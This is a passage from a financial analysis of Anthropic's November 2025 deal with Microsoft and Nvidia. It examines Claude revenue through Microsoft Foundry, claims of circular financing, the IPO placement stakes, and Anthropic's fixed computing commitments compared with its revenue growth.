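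Foundry's first year partly supports Gogia's view. Paying for Claude became simpler, but buyers must now choose between two kinds of hosting with different models, features and data locations, and check who processes the data on each cloud. A second supplier is worth this extra work for an American company with few restrictions on its data, but a European bank may be unable to use Claude because of where its data is held or who processes it.

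### The money from Claude sales

The best published figure for Microsoft's spending on Anthropic's models comes from Holmes's *Cowork Versus Copilot*, which reported that in January 2026 Microsoft was on track to spend more than $500 million a year on them for Copilot. (The Decoder, citing the same outlet, wrote "nearly" $500 million.) That was 5 to 6 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which was $9 billion according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Anthropic owes Microsoft far more for computing, an average of at least $6.7 billion a year over the contract. Microsoft's spending may have changed a good deal since January.

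Press accounts of Anthropic's S-1 give neither the value of Claude sales through Foundry nor the share that Microsoft keeps. The nearest guide is Anthropic's business with Amazon and Google, which 龙 (2026) describes in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, drawing on Reuters' reading of the confidential draft. Sales through those two clouds came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution, or roughly 16 cents per dollar of sales. Foundry sold Claude for only the last six weeks of that year, so its share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue was probably tiny.

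If Microsoft charged the same rate, it would keep about $160 million of every $1 billion that customers spent on Claude in Foundry. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue and the provider's share as a marketing cost, so it would report $1 billion of revenue. If it counted only what it received, it would report about $840 million, but its profit would be the same. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says accounting rules require this method because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service.

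## The investments and the dispute over circular financing

Critics call the November 2025 deal circular financing because a supplier that invests in a customer may be paying for some of its own sales. How well this describes the deal depends on how much Nvidia and Microsoft invested compared with what Anthropic will spend on Azure, and on whether Anthropic earns enough from its customers to cover the rest.

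### How the money moves

Nvidia and Microsoft pay cash for new Anthropic shares. Anthropic pays Microsoft for capacity on Azure, and Microsoft buys Nvidia systems to provide it, so some of Nvidia's money can come back to it as sales. Microsoft has to buy the systems first, because Anthropic pays only as it receives capacity.

| Payment | What the payer records | What the recipient records |
|---|---|---|
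| Nvidia and Microsoft buy Anthropic shares | An investment | New share capital |
| Microsoft buys Nvidia systems | Equipment, with the cost spread over several years | Revenue on delivery |
| Anthropic pays for Azure capacity | A computing cost | Revenue as Microsoft supplies the capacity |

Suppose Microsoft invests $1 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends all of it on Azure. Microsoft has its cash back, reports $1 billion of revenue and owns $1 billion of shares. In effect, it has sold computing in exchange for shares. If the shares hold their value, this was an ordinary sale at a fair price. If they become worthless, Microsoft gave the computing away, but the revenue stays in its past accounts and the loss appears separately as a fall in the value of an investment. Revenue alone therefore cannot show whether a circular deal was good.

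Less of Nvidia's money is likely to return to it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, and Nvidia supplies only part of that equipment. Anthropic's payments also have to cover Microsoft's electricity, staff and profit.

In *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, Nvidia discloses that its investments include "AI model makers that purchase our products directly or through" cloud providers. Nvidia put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the year to January 2026, equal to about 8 percent of its revenue.

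### What Nvidia and Microsoft have paid

The companies' joint statement gave no valuation, but CNBC reported at the time that the deal valued Anthropic at about $350 billion. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* says that round included "a portion" of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had pledged, but gives no amount.

The next known payments came with Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. It also sold $26.0 billion of shares at the same price to seven of its suppliers in a private placement (Anthropic, 2026). Nvidia paid $10.0 billion and Microsoft $1.0 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which took the amounts from the final prospectus.

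| Date | Valuation of Anthropic | From Nvidia | From Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, pledges | About $350 billion (reported) | Up to $10 billion | Up to $5 billion |
| February 2026, funding round | $380 billion | Part of the pledge | Part of the pledge |
| November 2026, placement | About $1.1 trillion | $10.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

The $1.1 trillion figure includes only existing shares. Cape Fear Advisors get about $1.5 trillion when they include shares that Anthropic may still have to issue to employees, Amazon and others.

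It is unclear whether Nvidia's $10.0 billion was the money it had pledged a year earlier. Cape Fear Advisors link the two but say that the link is their own. *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats the earlier pledge as separate. This reading fits the February round better, because if Nvidia had already invested part of a pledge capped at $10 billion, a further $10.0 billion would exceed the cap. Nvidia has therefore probably invested more than it promised in 2025. Microsoft has invested at least $1.0 billion plus its part of the February round, which may or may not add up to $5 billion.

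Nvidia's shares from the placement amount to about 0.9 percent of Anthropic, and Microsoft's to about 0.09 percent. Both companies' full stakes are larger because they also bought shares earlier. Amazon owns 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. American companies generally have to list only shareholders with more than 5 percent in a prospectus.

Nvidia and Microsoft gained little control through the placement. They received Class N shares, which have no vote on ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The placement was conditional on the public offering, which went ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). At least one of the seven buyers, the chip maker AMD, had tied its investment to a sale. Its $2.5 billion counted towards a promise in its hardware supply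 agreement with Anthropic.

### How much of the Azure bill the suppliers could have funded

The pledges can be compared with Anthropic's Azure commitment, both as announced and as it stood in November 2026.

| Pledge | Share of the original $30 billion | Share of $49.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, $10 billion | 33% | 20% |
| Microsoft, $5 billion | 17% | 10% |
| Both, $15 billion | 50% | 30% |

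Even if Anthropic had received all $15 billion and spent it only on Azure, it would have needed other money for half of the original commitment and about 70 percent of the enlarged one. Cape Fear Advisors puts the minimum in the final prospectus at $47.2 billion, which raises the shares in the last column by at most about one percentage point.

The limit is higher if the two companies paid their pledges in full and also bought the placement shares, for a total investment of $26 billion, or 53 percent of $49.2 billion. Anthropic would still need to find almost half of the money elsewhere, and it has many other suppliers to pay.

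These percentages do not show whether demand for Anthropic's computing is real. The amount its customers pay is a better test. Much of Anthropic's other money also came from investors, and an Azure bill paid with a pension fund's money is no better evidence of demand than one paid with Microsoft's. A supplier's investment may also encourage others to invest, and so support more spending than its own size suggests. But a young company can use a supplier's money to buy computing that it then sells at a profit.

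### Whether the demand is real

News reports questioned the deal's circularity from the start, and Durán's report described it as a "circular tech tie-up" in the headline. That month, the investor Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued more broadly that suppliers were funding almost all of the AI industry's customers and that demand from end users was tiny. Burry held options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell.

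Nvidia, which had at least as much at stake as Burry, replied in a memo to analysts that it did not depend on vendor financing to increase its sales, and that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from others. Dario Amodei, who also had at least as much at stake, defended such deals at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. He argued that a young company cannot pay for a large block of computing at the start, so a supplier helps with the first part and the customer pays the rest as its revenue grows. He added that a company could overextend itself by taking on too many of these deals.

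Anthropic's later accounts support the defenders on this point. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, more than twelve times the $1.382 billion of a year earlier, according to the amended filing quoted by Rijo. Revenue also grew much faster than the computing bill, which matters because growth alone can come from selling below cost. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that computing and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026.

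Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Some of this revenue is circular too, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use. Microsoft's share is probably small, since the $500 million a year it was on track to spend in January is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Other customers may be spending money they raised from investors during the AI boom. That would make their demand less durable, but Nvidia and Microsoft would not have created that demand.

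Anthropic has also spent little of the $141 billion it had raised from investors and still had $131 billion, Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, according to Tully. Burry's accusation therefore fits Anthropic poorly, at least so far, though most of its commitments, including the Azure minimum, fall due later.

### Valuations that support one another

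Critics also worry that suppliers can raise the value of their own investments. Nvidia records a stake in a private company at cost, less any impairment, and adjusts that value when the company sells similar shares at a different price. If Nvidia and other suppliers buy into a new funding round at a higher price, Nvidia can raise the recorded value of the shares it already holds and report a gain. The higher valuation makes it easier for the private company to raise more money and buy more chips.

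Amazon's investment shows how uncertain private valuations can be. Amazon lent Anthropic money through notes that convert into a fixed number of shares. Shortly before the listing, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Changes in the value of convertible notes also caused most of Anthropic's $80 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, so the loss is almost useless as a measure of how well Anthropic sells Claude.

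The listing provided a more independent price. Public investors bought about $93.5 billion of shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The seven suppliers bought 22 percent of all the shares sold, but they had agreed to pay whatever price the public offering set. Public investors put in more than three times as much money as the suppliers, so it would be hard to argue that suppliers alone were supporting the valuation. The public investors could still be wrong about Anthropic's value, and some may have been reassured by Nvidia's presence.

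### How losses could spread

If AI spending falls, Nvidia could lose sales while its investments also lose value. James Kisner of the equity research firm Water Tower Research called this being "double exposed" in an interview for *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Nvidia spent the $58.1 billion in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times what it had spent on other companies' shares a year earlier. Kisner said Nvidia could afford the investments, but that a cynic could accuse the company of "generating their own demand".

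The Anthropic investment is a small part of this exposure. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, so $10 billion is about eight days of sales. Even if Microsoft passed all $49.2 billion on to Nvidia, spread evenly over the contract's 80 months, the payments would be less than 2 percent of Nvidia's current revenue. Nvidia could write off the whole stake without serious harm, though whatever ruined Anthropic would probably hurt Nvidia's other customers too.

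Microsoft has more to lose as Anthropic's supplier than as its shareholder. It may have invested $5 billion or $6 billion, but it expects to receive more than $47 billion from Anthropic for Azure and has to build or rent the capacity first. If Anthropic could not pay, Microsoft could offer the machines to other customers, but a slump bad enough to bankrupt Anthropic would probably also lower the price of computing.

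The deal also spread risk usefully by making the AI economy less dependent on OpenAI, as Gil Luria argued. An industry with two large model developers is less vulnerable to the failure of either, unless both fail for the same reason.

### Vendor financing and Nvidia's plan for OpenAI

The usual comparison is with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent young network companies money to buy their equipment. Many of these customers later failed, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and future sales.

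The Anthropic deal differs from the telecommunications suppliers' financing in two ways. First, Nvidia and Microsoft bought shares, so Anthropic doesn't have to repay them, and they can lose no more on the shares than they paid. Second, Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, buys Nvidia's systems and still has to pay for them if Anthropic fails. The telecommunications suppliers had no such buyer between them and the companies they financed.

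Nvidia's plan for OpenAI was closer to the old model. Under the September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia would have invested up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed more Nvidia systems. Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia disclosed no such link in their deal.

The OpenAI plan did not go ahead in that form. Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round in February 2026, and Huang said in March that the full $100 billion was probably no longer on offer. By August, Nvidia had also committed up to $105 billion in credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Osmonbekov puts Nvidia's credit guarantees at a total of $118 billion, including the Ohio project.

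A guarantee costs the guarantor little unless the borrower defaults, in which case the guarantor may have to pay. A customer's failure would therefore hurt Nvidia much as customers' failures hurt Lucent. Nvidia's Colette Kress told analysts that the company was willing to help finance selected customers' data centres after studying their plans and financial strength.

Anthropic also has an arrangement of this kind with another supplier, Broadcom. Zinner reports that Broadcom leases computing equipment to Anthropic and provides financing specifically for the rent. The dot-com comparison therefore fits the Azure deal poorly, though it is a fair warning about some of the financing that followed.

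### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Most of Anthropic's computing bills are fixed, but its customers can usually cut their spending or switch to a competitor at short notice. Tully counted $630 billion of major computing deals in the original S-1 and found that 70 percent, or about $441 billion, could not be cancelled.

The listing gave Anthropic more time to find the money for its commitments. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments in the middle of 2026, then raised about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from its suppliers. The total, before fees and later spending, is roughly $240 billion. That is more than three times the $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026, but only about half of the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, and Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs. Most of the rest would have to come from customers,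 unless investors provide it.

Those customers have so far spent more every quarter, but growth is slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and by 47 percent from the second to the third, which is still very fast. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) drew attention to the slowdown. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI, partly because users disliked several Claude models, and expected growth to pick up again. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent in September, which means that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Because that increase came during a boom, it is weak evidence of what they would do in a slump.

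Investors had become more nervous about AI by the time Anthropic listed. Nvidia was worth $3.7 trillion on 18 November 2026, down from more than $5 trillion a year earlier, even though its quarterly revenue had doubled. Anthropic still sold its shares above the expected range that day. A longer fall could make it harder for Anthropic to raise money again, and some of the financing its suppliers have promised might not arrive when Anthropic needed it most. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion more, but its purchase at the listing has since reduced that amount by as much as half. Google can also defer funding tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them.
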